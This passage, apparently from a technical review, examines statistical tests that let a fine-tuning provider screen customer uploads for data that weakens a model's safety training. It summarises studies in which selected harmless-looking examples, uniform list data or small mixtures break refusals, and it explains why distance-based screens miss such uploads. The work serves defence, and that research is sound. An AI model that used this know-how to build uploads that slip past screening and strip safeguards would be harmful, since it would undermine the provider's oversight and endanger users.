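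These findings apply only partly to fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues studied whether a fixed model predicts well on new inputs, whereas a provider worries about how training on the new data will change the model. The formula does not cover that case, and CALD would need a redesign for models that write text. The MMD should still raise false alarms, because it is computed from two samples and uses no information about what makes a model unsafe. The false alarm rate may be less extreme for text. On the one benign text dataset, Amazon reviews turned into embeddings, the MMD flagged 34% of batches and CALD flagged 8% or 13%, depending on the model. But customers' uploads probably differ from one another far more than batches of product reviews do.

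### Allowing some distance

The simplest repair is to tolerate a set amount of difference. The provider picks a distance τ and tests

H₀: MMD(P, Q) ≤ τ against H₁: MMD(P, Q) > τ,

where P is the upload's distribution and Q the reference distribution. Shuffling the labels no longer gives the right threshold, because it simulates two identical distributions. When the distributions differ, however, the estimate of the squared MMD approximately follows a normal distribution around the true value, with a standard deviation of s/√m. The provider can estimate s from the data and flag the upload at a 5% false alarm rate if

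MMD²ᵤ > τ² + 1.645 s/√m.

With τ = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the threshold is 0.073 for 100 examples on each side and 0.047 for 2,500. As the samples grow, it approaches τ² = 0.04 instead of zero, so a law firm at a distance of 0.17 (0.029 when squared) can upload as many summaries as it likes with little risk of a false alarm. The rule is unreliable for the smallest uploads because the normal approximation needs a fairly large sample.

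The tolerance also lets a small share of harmful examples go undetected. A share ε of harmful examples moves the firm's upload by ε times the distance between its harmful and harmless parts. With a Gaussian kernel that distance is at most 1.41, so 2% of harmful examples can move the upload by at most 0.02 × 1.41, or 0.028. The upload would then lie at most 0.198 from the reference set, still within the tolerance, whatever the harmful examples contained. A provider that lowered τ to catch them would start rejecting clean data from other firms.

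### Comparing with a safe set and a harmful set

A single distance gives no direction. With two reference sets, one safe and one harmful, the provider can test which of them the upload resembles more. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, developed such a test to decide which of two image generators produces pictures closer to real ones. For a provider, with S for the safe set and H for the harmful set, the hypotheses would be

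H₀: MMD(P, S) ≤ MMD(P, H) against H₁: MMD(P, S) > MMD(P, H).

The null hypothesis can be true for an upload that matches neither set, which removes the main objection to the ordinary test. The statistic is the difference between the two squared distances, D = MMD²ᵤ(P, S) − MMD²ᵤ(P, H), and for large samples the p-value is

p = Φ(−√m D / s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and s again measures the sampling variation. The two distances share the uploaded examples and so tend to err together. The formula for s takes this into account, and in simulations Bounliphone and colleagues got more power this way than by splitting the shared sample in two.

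Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 within the safe set, 0.60 within the harmful set, 0.30 between the upload and the safe set, and 0.45 between the upload and the harmful set. The similarity within the upload appears in both distances and cancels, so

D = 0.50 − 0.60 − 2(0.30) + 2(0.45) = 0.20.

With 100 uploaded examples and s = 0.8, the p-value is Φ(−2.5), or 0.006, so the provider would flag the upload. The provider could also run the test in the other direction and send an upload for review if neither result is significant. *Fast Non-Parametric Tests of Relative Dependency and Similarity* (2016) counts such inconclusive outcomes separately when it compares image generators.

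Because the similarity within the upload cancels, D is simply an average of scores for single examples, each based on the example's similarity to the two reference sets. The test can add up faint signals across hundreds of examples, but it cannot use anything that shows only when uploaded examples are compared with one another, such as heavy repetition. It also reacts weakly to mixed uploads. If the harmless part of an upload follows the safe set and the rest follows the harmful set, then

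D = (2ε − 1) MMD²(S, H),

which is positive only when more than half the examples are harmful. The provider would have to flag uploads well before D reaches zero, and the test itself gives no guidance on how early.

Topic can also skew this test. If the harmful set contains many chemistry questions and the safe set contains few, a chemistry tutor's upload may be closer to the harmful set. Both sets need to cover the same subjects so that they differ mainly in safety.

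Song and colleagues applied a relative test to text. According to *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), their method reduces false positives by testing whether a text is closer to human or to machine writing. The closest application to fine-tuning is Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), which *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) introduced in order to clean a dataset rather than to accept or reject it. SOT gives each uploaded example a weight and chooses the weights w that minimise

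(1 − λ) OT(P(w), S) − λ OT(P(w), H).

Here P(w) is the weighted upload, and OT is the optimal transport distance, the least total work needed to move one distribution's mass onto the other. The first term pulls the upload towards the safe set, and the second pushes it away from the harmful one. With λ = 0.5 and squared MMDs in place of the transport distances, the expression would equal half of D.

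In the main experiments, each upload had 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The safe set contained 50 examples from the customer's own task, and the harmful set contained 5,000 from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. SOT trained on the 80% of uploaded examples with the highest weights, giving more influence to those weighted higher. A language model then judged the tuned model's answers to 1,000 red-team prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B and a dataset of general instructions, the harmfulness score was 0.426 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.197 with SOT. On news classification and two mathematics datasets, it fell from 0.29–0.40 to 0.03–0.08. With Qwen3-8B, scores fell from 0.63–0.67 to 0.17–0.24. Usefulness changed little in most cases.

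SOT's advantage over simpler filters varied. On one of the mathematics datasets, a method that only grades examples for quality reached 0.075 with Llama, against 0.074 for SOT. Further runs on the general instructions separate the effects of the two reference sets:

| Reference sets | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0.426 |
| Harmful set only | 0.441 |
| Safe set only | 0.224 |
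| Both | 0.197 |
| Both, with a different harmful set | 0.194 |
| Both, with a general safe set | 0.543 |

The safe set contributed most to the ranking of examples, and the harmful set helped only when combined with it. This is some evidence for using two references, but it comes from ranking examples within an upload. A provider that wants to flag whole datasets has to compare uploads from different customers, which differ much more in subject matter.

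### Matching the reference to the customer's field

The last row of the table shows how much the choice of safe set matters. When the experimenters replaced the 50 examples from the customer's task with safe examples from BeaverTails, the tuned model became more harmful than with no defence. This may be because BeaverTails pairs risky questions with safe answers, so making an upload more like it favours examples with risky questions.

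A provider could therefore keep a library of harmless reference sets, one for each field, and measure MMD(P, Q_d), where Q_d is the set for the customer's field d. It would compare the law firm's summaries with other legal summaries, so the legal vocabulary would no longer count against the firm. The reference sets could be small. SOT came close to its best results with 10 to 50 safe examples, although a test that estimates a distance may need more.

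The reference set in the SOT experiments matched the upload more closely than most providers could manage, because its safe examples came from the same dataset as the harmless part of the upload. A provider would have to ask the customer for such examples and check them by hand, since a dishonest customer could supply a reference set with the same faults as the upload. Without the customer's help, the provider could use the nearest set in its library, but an upload from a new field would still look suspicious. Even datasets from the same field, such as those of two law firms, differ in style and format, so the null hypothesis would still be false, though the sets would differ less.

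### Pairing each answer with the model's own

A provider can remove the effect of topic without knowing the customer's field. An upload consists of prompts xᵢ and answers yᵢ. The provider gives the same prompts to its safety-trained model, collects the model's answers ŷᵢ, and compares the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with the pairs (xᵢ, ŷᵢ). Both collections contain exactly the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the answers. In terms of the kernel's second space, where φ gives the position of a pair, the squared distance is

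‖(1/m) Σ [φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]‖².

The provider has to shuffle answers only within each prompt. It swaps the customer's answer and the model's answer to each prompt with a probability of one half, then recomputes the distance once it has gone through all the prompts. The smallest upload that OpenAI accepts has ten prompts, which allow 1,024 combinations of swaps. The smallest possible p-value is then 2/1,024, or about 0.002, so even an upload of that size can give a significant result.

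The statistical approach tests for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs separately from a change in the inputs. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) develops separate tests for several kinds of shift. In its simulations, each test gained power as its own kind of shift grew and did not respond to the other kinds. DataShield, a method for screening fine-tuning data, also uses a paired reference.

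When only refusal rates were compared, the law firm's summaries looked as suspicious as 500 risky requests answered in full. Pairing each uploaded answer with the model's own answer to the same request solves this problem. Suppose the model would refuse 20 of the 500 risky requests. Its refusal rate is then 4%, against 0% for the upload, and all 20 differences point the same way. Randomly swapping the answers within each pair would produce that result about twice in a million tries. The model would not refuse to summarise a contract, so both rates are zero for the law firm and the test does not flag its upload.

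Comparing only refusals will miss harmless-looking data that weaken safety without containing any request the model would refuse. To catch these data, the provider has to compare more features of the answers, but then the customer's preferred tone, length and format will also count as differences. Most customers fine-tune because they want answers unlike the model's own. Even the refusal comparison would flag a security company's dataset if it answered legitimate questions that the model wrongly refuses. So although pairing removes the effect of topic, the provider still needs a rule for how much difference is acceptable. Pairing also takes more computation than the other comparisons, because the model has to write an answer to every prompt in the test, though the provider could use a random subset of a very large upload.

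### Calibrating on whole datasets

Each of these comparisons produces a number, and the provider still has to decide how large a number is too large. It can do so by treating datasets, not examples, as the unit. The provider collects K datasets known to be harmless and computes the same statistic for each, giving S₁, …, S_K. It then computes S* for the new upload and ranks it among them:

p = (1 + number of harmless datasets with Sₖ ≥ S*) / (K + 1).

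If three of 99 harmless datasets score at least as high as the upload, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. The method works with any statistic for which high values are suspicious, including a distance from a matched reference set or the difference D, so the provider does not have to guess how far below zero to set the alarm threshold for D. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of harmless datasets, so a 1% false alarm rate requires at least 99 of them.

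The null hypothesis is now that the upload is an ordinary harmless dataset, which can be true of a law firm's upload. The p-value is valid if a harmless upload is exchangeable with the K datasets, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The upload's rank is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to K + 1, so the probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions or the sample size.

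Nguyen and colleagues use the same argument for CALD, but they calibrate it on batches from a single familiar source. Their guarantee covers new batches from that source but not benign shifts, which explains how a test with a 5% false alarm rate could flag every batch of a harmless dataset. A provider needs calibration datasets that differ from one another as much as real customers' data do. To know that these datasets are harmless, it has to fine-tune the model on each one and measure the attack success rate, and it may have to repeat this for every base model.

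Exchangeability can fail in less obvious ways. Distances estimated from 50 examples are noisier than those from 5,000, so the provider should compare datasets of the same size or draw equal subsamples. Customers' needs change, so last year's uploads may not represent this year's. The provider also has to fix the kernel, the encoder and every other setting before it sees the new upload. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover their main results, because they chose a learning rate using data they knew to be shifted.

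A valid false alarm rate is an average over all harmless uploads. If specialist firms supply 10% of these and receive all the false alarms, an overall rate of 5% means half of the specialists' harmless uploads fail. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) finds that shift tests behave differently from one dataset to another and proposes adapting the significance level to each dataset. A provider could similarly rank a law firm's dataset only against those of other law firms, but it would need a full set of verified datasets for every field, including fields in which it has only one customer.

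## Does a dataset's distance from a reference set predict loss of safety?

Calibrating a test on harmless datasets controls its false alarm rate whatever statistic the provider uses. But the test can detect a loss of safety only if the statistic is higher for uploads that weaken safety than for uploads that don't. Researchers have linked greater damage to fine-tuning data that is close to harmful data, is an outlier among harmless data, has little variety, or is close to the model's safety training data. Whether a large distance suggests more or less risk therefore depends on the reference set.

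### Harmless examples that do unusual damage

He and colleagues picked harmless examples that were close to harmful ones and far from safe ones. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for outliers instead. Their score reflects how strongly training on an example would affect the model, so they needed no harmful examples for comparison.

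Guan and colleagues tested both selections on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained chat model. They removed openly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time, and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 330 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The original model scored 1.18, and fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised the score to 3.55. The table gives averages over three runs.

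| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 examples chosen for closeness to harmful data | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

Both selections damaged safety about as much as openly harmful data did, while random examples did essentially no damage. The outliers chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also made six other models less safe, including a Llama model ten times as large.

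If a provider used Alpaca as its reference set, a random subset would be at a distance of about zero and a selected subset probably somewhat further away, so distance and harm would rise together. But an example that is an outlier in its effect on the model's weights need not be an outlier in an encoder's embeddings. Guan and colleagues also found that a mixture of 2,000 Dolly examples became substantially more damaging when only 1% of it came from their selection. Such a small share barely changes the dataset's distance from the reference set, so a small distance does not guarantee safety.

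The selections may also matter less for newer models. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three newer models on the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method selects. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.59, again on a scale of 1 to 5, against 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. The scores for Qwen3-4B were 1.04 and 1.00. Wang and colleagues trained only a small subset of the weights, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier results.

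Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, question whether selection is needed. They compared 100 random harmless examples with the examples whose training effects conflicted most, and least, with safety. All three subsets damaged safety to a similar degree. Across their settings, training on 100 harmless examples raised ASR from near zero to as much as 85.7%. This result is hard to reconcile with the random subsets in the table, which left Llama-2-7B-Chat unharmed. Guo and colleagues ran their own safety training, which may have produced more fragile models than Meta's. For a model that fragile, nearly every upload is dangerous, and no distance between datasets would separate the safe ones from the rest.

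### Sameness within the upload

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dataset does more damage to safety when its examples resemble one another. They sorted Alpaca into 20 groups by Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal representations, then fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from a group of requests for lists ("Give three tips for staying healthy"). A classifier judged 56.33% of the model's answers to harmful prompts unsafe, up from 0% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples closest to harmful data led to 40.67%. With Dolly, the rate was 68.67% for a group of similar examples and 52.33% for the examples closest to harmful data. Openly harmful data led to 75%.

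Hsiung and colleagues conclude that uniform data make the model fit narrowly and lose its safety training in the process. But He and colleagues had already found that list-format examples were common among the most damaging ones, and the published samples from the Dolly group also have mostly short, list-like answers. Separating the effect of uniformity from that of format would require testing an equally uniform group in another format, or lists on widely varied subjects and in varied styles.

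The squared MMD increases with the average similarity between examples within the upload, E[k(x, x′)]. If two uploads have the same average similarity to the reference set, the more uniform one is therefore further from it. The relative test with a safe and a harmful set ignores this uniformity. That might be tolerable, since legitimate uploads are often uniform too. A law firm's 500 contract summaries may resemble one another as closely as 500 lists do.

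### Similarity to the safety-training data

In their main experiment, Hsiung and colleagues built their own safety-trained models so that they could control the data that taught the models to refuse. They trained the untuned Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with harmful prompts and safe answers. They used either all 7,774 harmful prompts or a subset of 1,000 or 5,000. For each customer dataset, they chose the subset most similar to it, the least similar, or a random one. They measured similarity as the average cosine similarity between internal representations.

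They then fine-tuned the models on four datasets: 100 list-format examples, 100 openly harmful examples, Alpaca, and SAMSum (16,000 chat conversations with summaries). The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after this fine-tuning. The number of safety-training examples was 5,000 in every column except the last.

| Customer's data | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
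| List-format examples | 74.33 | 72.67 | 71.67 | 69.67 |
| Openly harmful examples | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 | 64.00 |
| Alpaca | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 | 32.33 |
| SAMSum | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 | 29.67 |

Low similarity gave safer models for three of the four datasets, with scores 3 to 5 points lower. For the fourth, which was openly harmful data, low similarity gave a higher score (69.67%) than high similarity (67.00%). Hsiung and colleagues nonetheless write that low similarity "consistently" gave lower scores. When they mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data as a defence, low similarity again gave the lower score (40.67% against 46.67%).

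The gaps are small partly because the subsets overlap. Any two sets of 5,000 drawn from 7,774 prompts share at least 2,226. The full set includes all the similar examples, yet it did better than the least similar subset in every row, so the amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the customer's data.

The abstract puts the benefit of low similarity at up to 10.33 points. This matches the result for Llama-2-13B on SAMSum, where 80.33% of answers were unsafe with similar safety data and 70.00% with dissimilar data. But before the customer's fine-tuning, the 13B models with similar safety data already gave 16.67% unsafe answers on average, compared with 10.33% for those with dissimilar data. Fine-tuning on SAMSum added about 64 points for the first group and 60 for the second, so most of the 10-point gap was probably there from the start. The published tables also contain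 larger gaps, up to 20 points for Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum with 1,000 safety examples, where the average starting scores differed by only 2 points.

The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Across all five models in the published tables, low similarity gave the safer model in 35 of the 36 comparisons without a defence. The exception is the openly harmful data in the table above. Unequal starting points explain some of these results, but not those for Llama-2-7B, where the models started within half a point of each other.

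Hsiung and colleagues compared how harmful models with different safety data became after training on the same upload. A provider screening uploads has one model and many customers, so it needs to compare how harmful the same model becomes after training on different uploads. Based on their comparison, Hsiung and colleagues recommend measuring an upload's similarity to the safety data of several candidate models and fine-tuning the model with the lowest similarity. This helps in choosing a model for an upload but doesn't show which uploads are dangerous.

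Similarity may also be a proxy for variety. The least similar subsets had a wider spread of similarity scores than the most similar ones, and varied safety data may by itself make refusals more robust.

A provider that screened uploads by similarity to its safety data would have to flag those that were unusually close. But safety data consist of harmful requests and refusals, so the closest uploads would be those with the same kind of requests and refusals, which would probably strengthen the model's safety. Guan and colleagues found that adding as few as five safety examples to damaging data consistently reduced the harm.

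### Departure from the model's own answers

Another measure of distance compares each uploaded answer with the answer the model would have given, and there is some evidence that it matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, then trained the same model on them. Over five runs for each dataset, this reduced safety far less than training on the original answers did. With the Dolly questions, safety improved after one pass through the data, then ended slightly below its starting level. The questions and the training procedure were the same in both cases, so the loss of safety must come largely from what is new to the model in the answers.

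Datasets further from the reference set do not reliably cause a greater loss of safety, though. In a controlled study published in October 2026, Wang and colleagues trained models on harmless requests that the models initially tended to refuse, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer. They measured the behavioural gap as the share of these requests that the model refused before training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B under nine conditions and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 520 harmful prompts after 300 training steps.

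Ranking the conditions by gap was barely related to ranking them by harm. The rank correlation was 0.10, where 1 means the two orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. For example, the model had refused 91% of the training requests in one condition and 94% in another, but its ASR ended at 0.69 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

Wang and colleagues trained only one model per condition. With nine conditions, a rank correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so it does not rule out a real relationship. The pair with nearly equal gaps is better evidence, because its two models differ by 64 percentage points, far more than researchers have seen between random seeds.

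Their explanation is that a model can learn the same answers in two ways. If the requests share some superficial feature, the model can learn to answer requests with that feature and go on refusing everything else. If they don't, it learns to refuse less in general, including when requests are harmful. The size of the gap matters when there is no shared feature. Across four matched datasets with identical answers, the initial refusal rates were 6%, 18%, 49% and 88%, and the corresponding harm scores on the 1-to-5 scale were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. These too were single runs.

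In the same study, Wang and colleagues found that they could not detect a shortcut by how easily the altered requests could be told from the originals. A simple linear rule separated the two perfectly or almost perfectly in every condition. A classifier two-sample test would therefore have produced much the same result for the dataset that led to an ASR of 0.69 as for the one that led to 0.05.

### The geometric account

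Springer, Lee and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026) that the search for a similarity measure is misguided. They say safety loss depends on how the structure of the fine-tuning task interacts with the model's weights, and describe it as "task-dependent (not similarity based)".

They start from the change in the weights, Δθ. If this is small, the loss of safety is approximately

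½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's behaviour on safety examples reacts to a change in the weights in each direction. F is large in a few directions and close to zero in the rest. A model has billions of weights, so an update in a random direction would almost certainly miss the sensitive ones and do little harm.

Real updates are not random. Even if the first step avoids the sensitive directions, the next starts from a slightly different point, where the steepest way down has turned a little. Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, ∇g for its rate of change, and t for the training time. The weights then move by

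−t g + (t²/2) ∇g g + smaller terms.

The first term may have no component in the sensitive directions while the second does. Drift in those directions then grows with t², and safety loss, which depends on the square of the drift, grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the training time in this early phase would multiply the safety loss by at least 16. Springer and colleagues think this is why safety seems to collapse suddenly. If an upload pushes the model in the sensitive directions from the first step, safety loss starts sooner and grows with t².

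This explains how two datasets at the same distance from a reference set could have very different effects. One may bend the path of training towards the sensitive directions and the other away from them, even if neither contains text that looks dangerous. But the theorem only describes what happens if the path bends towards those directions. It doesn't identify which uploads make it do so, and Springer and colleagues say that calculating the necessary curvature for a large model still takes too much computation.

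Their experiments test a simpler quantity, an overlap score, which uses the actual weight change after fine-tuning in the formula with F. They computed it for seven datasets and two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. When they trained all the weights, openly harmful data and bad medical and financial advice scored clearly higher than chat summaries and school mathematics. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' gradient method, which damaged safety but scored much like ordinary data. With LoRA, which some fine-tuning services use, the score had no clear relationship to harm. Computing the score also requires a finished fine-tuning run, so a provider could not use it to decide whether to start one.

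The claim that harm is not based on similarity seems too strong. It rests mainly on earlier experiments. In the comparison by Hsiung and colleagues, choosing harmless examples for their similarity to harmful ones raised unsafe answers from 0% to 40.67%, so similarity in a model's internal representations evidently has some predictive value. The geometric account is a better argument against judging an uploaded dataset by its wording or subject matter.

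Guo and colleagues also trace the weakness to the model. After 100 harmless examples, a measure of how sensitive refusals are to small weight changes rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, while the corresponding measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. The tuned model still registered harmful requests internally, but this no longer led to a refusal. A distance computed with a separate encoder contains no information about the model, so it gives an upload the same value whichever model the customer chooses, even though the consequences can differ. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmless training data in different languages had different effects on safety, and that these effects depended on the model and the language of the test. Training Gemma-3-1B in every language except Irish made it much more compliant with harmful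 requests.

### Noise in the measurement of harm

Any correlation between distance and harm also depends on how well researchers measure the harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the largest gap between random seeds came from Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly. With the same data and settings, its harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Scores also varied more across repeated tests of a single tuned model than across repeated tests of the original model. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Larsen found that random choices in generating an answer changed whether a model complied or refused on about a quarter of prompts.

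A nine-point gap between seeds is larger than most of the differences Hsiung and colleagues found between similar and dissimilar safety data. They report one score per condition without error bars, so any one of their comparisons could be due to chance. But low similarity gave the better result in 35 of 36 comparisons, which noise of this kind would not produce, so the noise is more a reason to doubt the size of the effect than its existence.

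Random noise in the harm scores makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If the true harm of datasets has variance V and the noise has variance N, then on average

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(V / (V + N)).

Suppose the true ASR varies between uploads with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. A true correlation of 0.60 would then be measured as about 0.50. Averaging five training runs per dataset would raise the measured correlation to about 0.57, but would require five times as much training.

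A small and lopsided collection of datasets can have the opposite effect. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six datasets and looked for features, such as length, toxicity and the similarity between prompts and answers, whose ranking matched the ranking of the ASR. They measured the ASR under three automated attacks and averaged the results:

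| Fine-tuning data | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8 |
| Engineering | 20.0 |
| Alpaca | 20.4 |
| Legal | 21.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7 |
| Harmful, first set | 42.5 |
| Harmful, second set | 61.7 |

The four ordinary datasets differ by less than 2 points. The rates for the individual attacks are all multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with 80 test prompts, so each attack succeeded on at most two more prompts with the legal data than with Alpaca. Both harmful datasets are far above the rest. A feature that only recognised openly harmful data, and otherwise ordered the datasets at random, would have an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the ASR over these six datasets. A strong correlation here is therefore weak evidence that a two-sample test would work on the uploads for which a provider would want one, because a moderation classifier already catches the openly harmful ones.

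The legal data also give a rough idea of the risk from an upload like the law firm's. The 500 legal questions are very different in vocabulary and subject from a general collection such as Alpaca, but they reduced the model's safety by only about a point more than Alpaca did, a difference within the noise.

### What an unsigned distance can say

The four findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons, and a dataset can have several of the properties at once. For example, a hundred requests for short lists are similar to one another and unusual among general instructions. They may also be close to harmful examples in the model's internal representations, since instructions for doing harm are often written as numbered steps.

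They may also share a mechanism. In a single small training step on m examples, the harm h changes by approximately

−η ⟨∇h, (1/m) Σ gᵢ⟩,

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i, ∇h is the gradient of the harm, η is the learning rate and the angle brackets denote an inner product. Each example pushes the weights in some direction. Outliers, in the sense used by Guan and colleagues, push hard. In a uniform dataset the pushes agree and add up, where in a varied one they partly cancel. Examples close to harmful data push in similar directions to harmful data. And Hsiung and colleagues suggest that uploads close to the safety data act on the same weights that the safety training used. This is only a sketch, since it covers one step and leaves out the shortcuts and the curvature that come into play later in training.

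Unlike the inner product, a distance has no sign, so it can't distinguish uploads that differ from the reference set in opposite directions. If 4% of the reference set is refusals, the refusal-only kernel puts an upload with 8% refusals at the same distance as one with none. If the extra refusals are responses to harmful requests, the upload with 8% will probably make the model safer, while the one with none may make it less safe. A provider that flagged both as dangerous because of their distance would be wrong about the upload with 8%.

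A distance can still limit how much harm is possible, under a strong assumption. Suppose each example added a fixed amount to the harm, and this amount varied smoothly from one embedding to another in the sense that the kernel defines. Because the MMD is the largest difference in average scores over all such smooth functions, up to scale, it would follow that

|h(P) − h(Q)| ≤ C × MMD(P, Q),

where P is the upload's distribution, Q is the reference distribution, h is now the harm from training on each, and C measures how sharply the harm varies. A small distance would then be reassuring, while a large one would leave the harm anywhere between zero and the limit.

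The limit is too loose to be very useful. With a Gaussian kernel, replacing 1% of an upload moves it by at most 0.014 in MMD. If that were enough to raise the ASR by 10 percentage points, C would have to be at least 7 (with the ASR measured from 0 to 1). To rule out an increase of more than 5 points, the provider would then need to show that the distance was below about 0.007. A test on 50 examples with a threshold of 0.020 for the squared MMD cannot detect distances much below 0.14. The assumption is also doubtful, because the effect of an example depends on the others in the dataset, as the shortcuts show.

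A distance of zero means only that training on the upload should reduce safety about as much as training on the reference set would. A reference set can reduce safety even if its content is harmless. Training on Alpaca raised the share of unsafe answers from 3.33% to 32.33% in the most robust Llama-2-7B model that Hsiung and colleagues built. A provider that used Alpaca as its safe reference would approve an upload with the same effect. The provider has to verify reference data the same way as calibration datasets, by fine-tuning on them, preferably with several seeds.

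An unsigned distance could therefore help a provider pick out unfamiliar uploads for closer review, but it could not rank them by danger. Ranking them requires knowing which direction is harmful. Scores that project examples onto such a direction, or compare their gradients, predict harm better than unsigned distance does. These directions may not be visible in the text at all, since *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found that examples with very different surface content can change a model's weights in similar ways.

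## Which embedding makes a harmful shift visible?

The choice of embedding largely decides whether a test separates uploads by subject or by their likely effect on safety. A provider has four main options:

| Embedding | What it captures | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sentence encoder | Subject, wording and style | Anything specific to the model the customer will tune | One pass through a small model |
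| Hidden states of the target model | Subject and style, plus features that influence refusals | A small safety signal among larger differences in subject | One pass through the target model |
| Projection of hidden states onto one safety-related direction | Movement towards compliance or refusal | Harm that involves other directions | As above, plus a small set of paired examples |
| Gradients | How a training step on the example would change the weights | Effects that appear only later in training | A forward and a backward pass, with very long vectors to compress |

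Hidden states are the vectors a language model computes at each layer as it processes text. A gradient has one number for each trainable weight, showing how much a small change in that weight would change the training loss.

### Prompts, answers or both

A provider can embed the prompts, the answers, or each prompt together with its answer, and the choice affects which shifts a test can detect. Suppose an embedding records only whether a prompt is harmful and whether an answer is a refusal. Half the prompts in the reference set are harmful, and the answers refuse exactly those. An upload has the same mix of prompts but refuses the harmless ones and answers the harmful ones. Testing the prompts alone or the answers alone finds no difference, because half the prompts are harmful and half the answers are refusals in both datasets. Testing the pairs does find a difference, because the upload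 teaches the opposite behaviour for each kind of prompt.

Embedding only the prompts also makes safety training data look like an attack, because the prompts in both are harmful requests. Embedding only the answers fails in a less obvious case, which *Follow the Gradient* describes from work by Betley and colleagues. Models trained to write insecure code that nobody had asked for went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, while models trained on insecure code requested for educational purposes did not. The answers were insecure code in both cases, so the difference was in the requests.

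Averaging a language model's hidden states over the answer alone is a better way to embed a prompt-answer pair than joining the two texts and running a sentence encoder on them. The model processes the answer after the prompt, so its hidden states over the answer depend on what the user asked, and their average represents the answer in context. Joining the texts is the simplest method with a sentence encoder, but a 30-page contract in the prompt would then dominate the embedding, and the one-paragraph summary in the answer would have little effect on it.

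In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found evidence that prompts and answers carry separate safety signals. They computed one direction in Llama 3 8B's hidden states that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and another that separates compliant answers from refusals. In the middle layers the two directions were nearly at right angles. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's states for harmful prompts moved only slightly along the harmfulness direction but much further along the compliance direction. The tuned model's states still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model had become more likely to answer both. For harmless uploads, the provider should therefore look mainly at the answers in context.

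### Sentence encoders and raw hidden states

A general sentence encoder may capture mostly wording and topic, as the embeddings probably did when Kumar and colleagues separated collections of safety prompts. The evidence against using one is mostly indirect, because neither of the two 2026 methods called DataShield includes a sentence encoder among its baselines. The practical advantage of a sentence encoder is that a provider could embed its reference data once and reuse the embeddings for every model it sells.

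The target model's hidden states contain more relevant information, but measuring the distance between them doesn't necessarily reveal it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested several ways of scoring examples. For each score, they ranked harmless examples, divided the ranking into five bands of 1,000, and fine-tuned a separate model on each band. If a score works well, the models' ASR should fall steadily from the highest-ranked band to the lowest.

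One score measured each example's closeness to ten harmful examples in the model's final layer, following He and colleagues. For Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the ASRs from the highest-ranked band to the lowest were 9.6%, 16.4%, 52.2%, 27.6% and 25.6%, so the middle band did the most damage. LARF, another earlier method, first identifies the layer that most affects refusals, then compares each example with both safe and unsafe references. It did much better on the same data, with 84.2% for the highest band and 1.1% for the lowest. But with Llama-2-7B-Chat, LARF's highest and lowest bands both ended below 2%, while the middle band reached 15.8%. A competitor ran both methods, but the results still suggest that raw hidden states work only with the right layer and references, and that choices that suit one model may fail on another.

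### The compliance direction

DataShield (Zhang et al., June 2026) reduces each example's hidden states to a single number in three steps.

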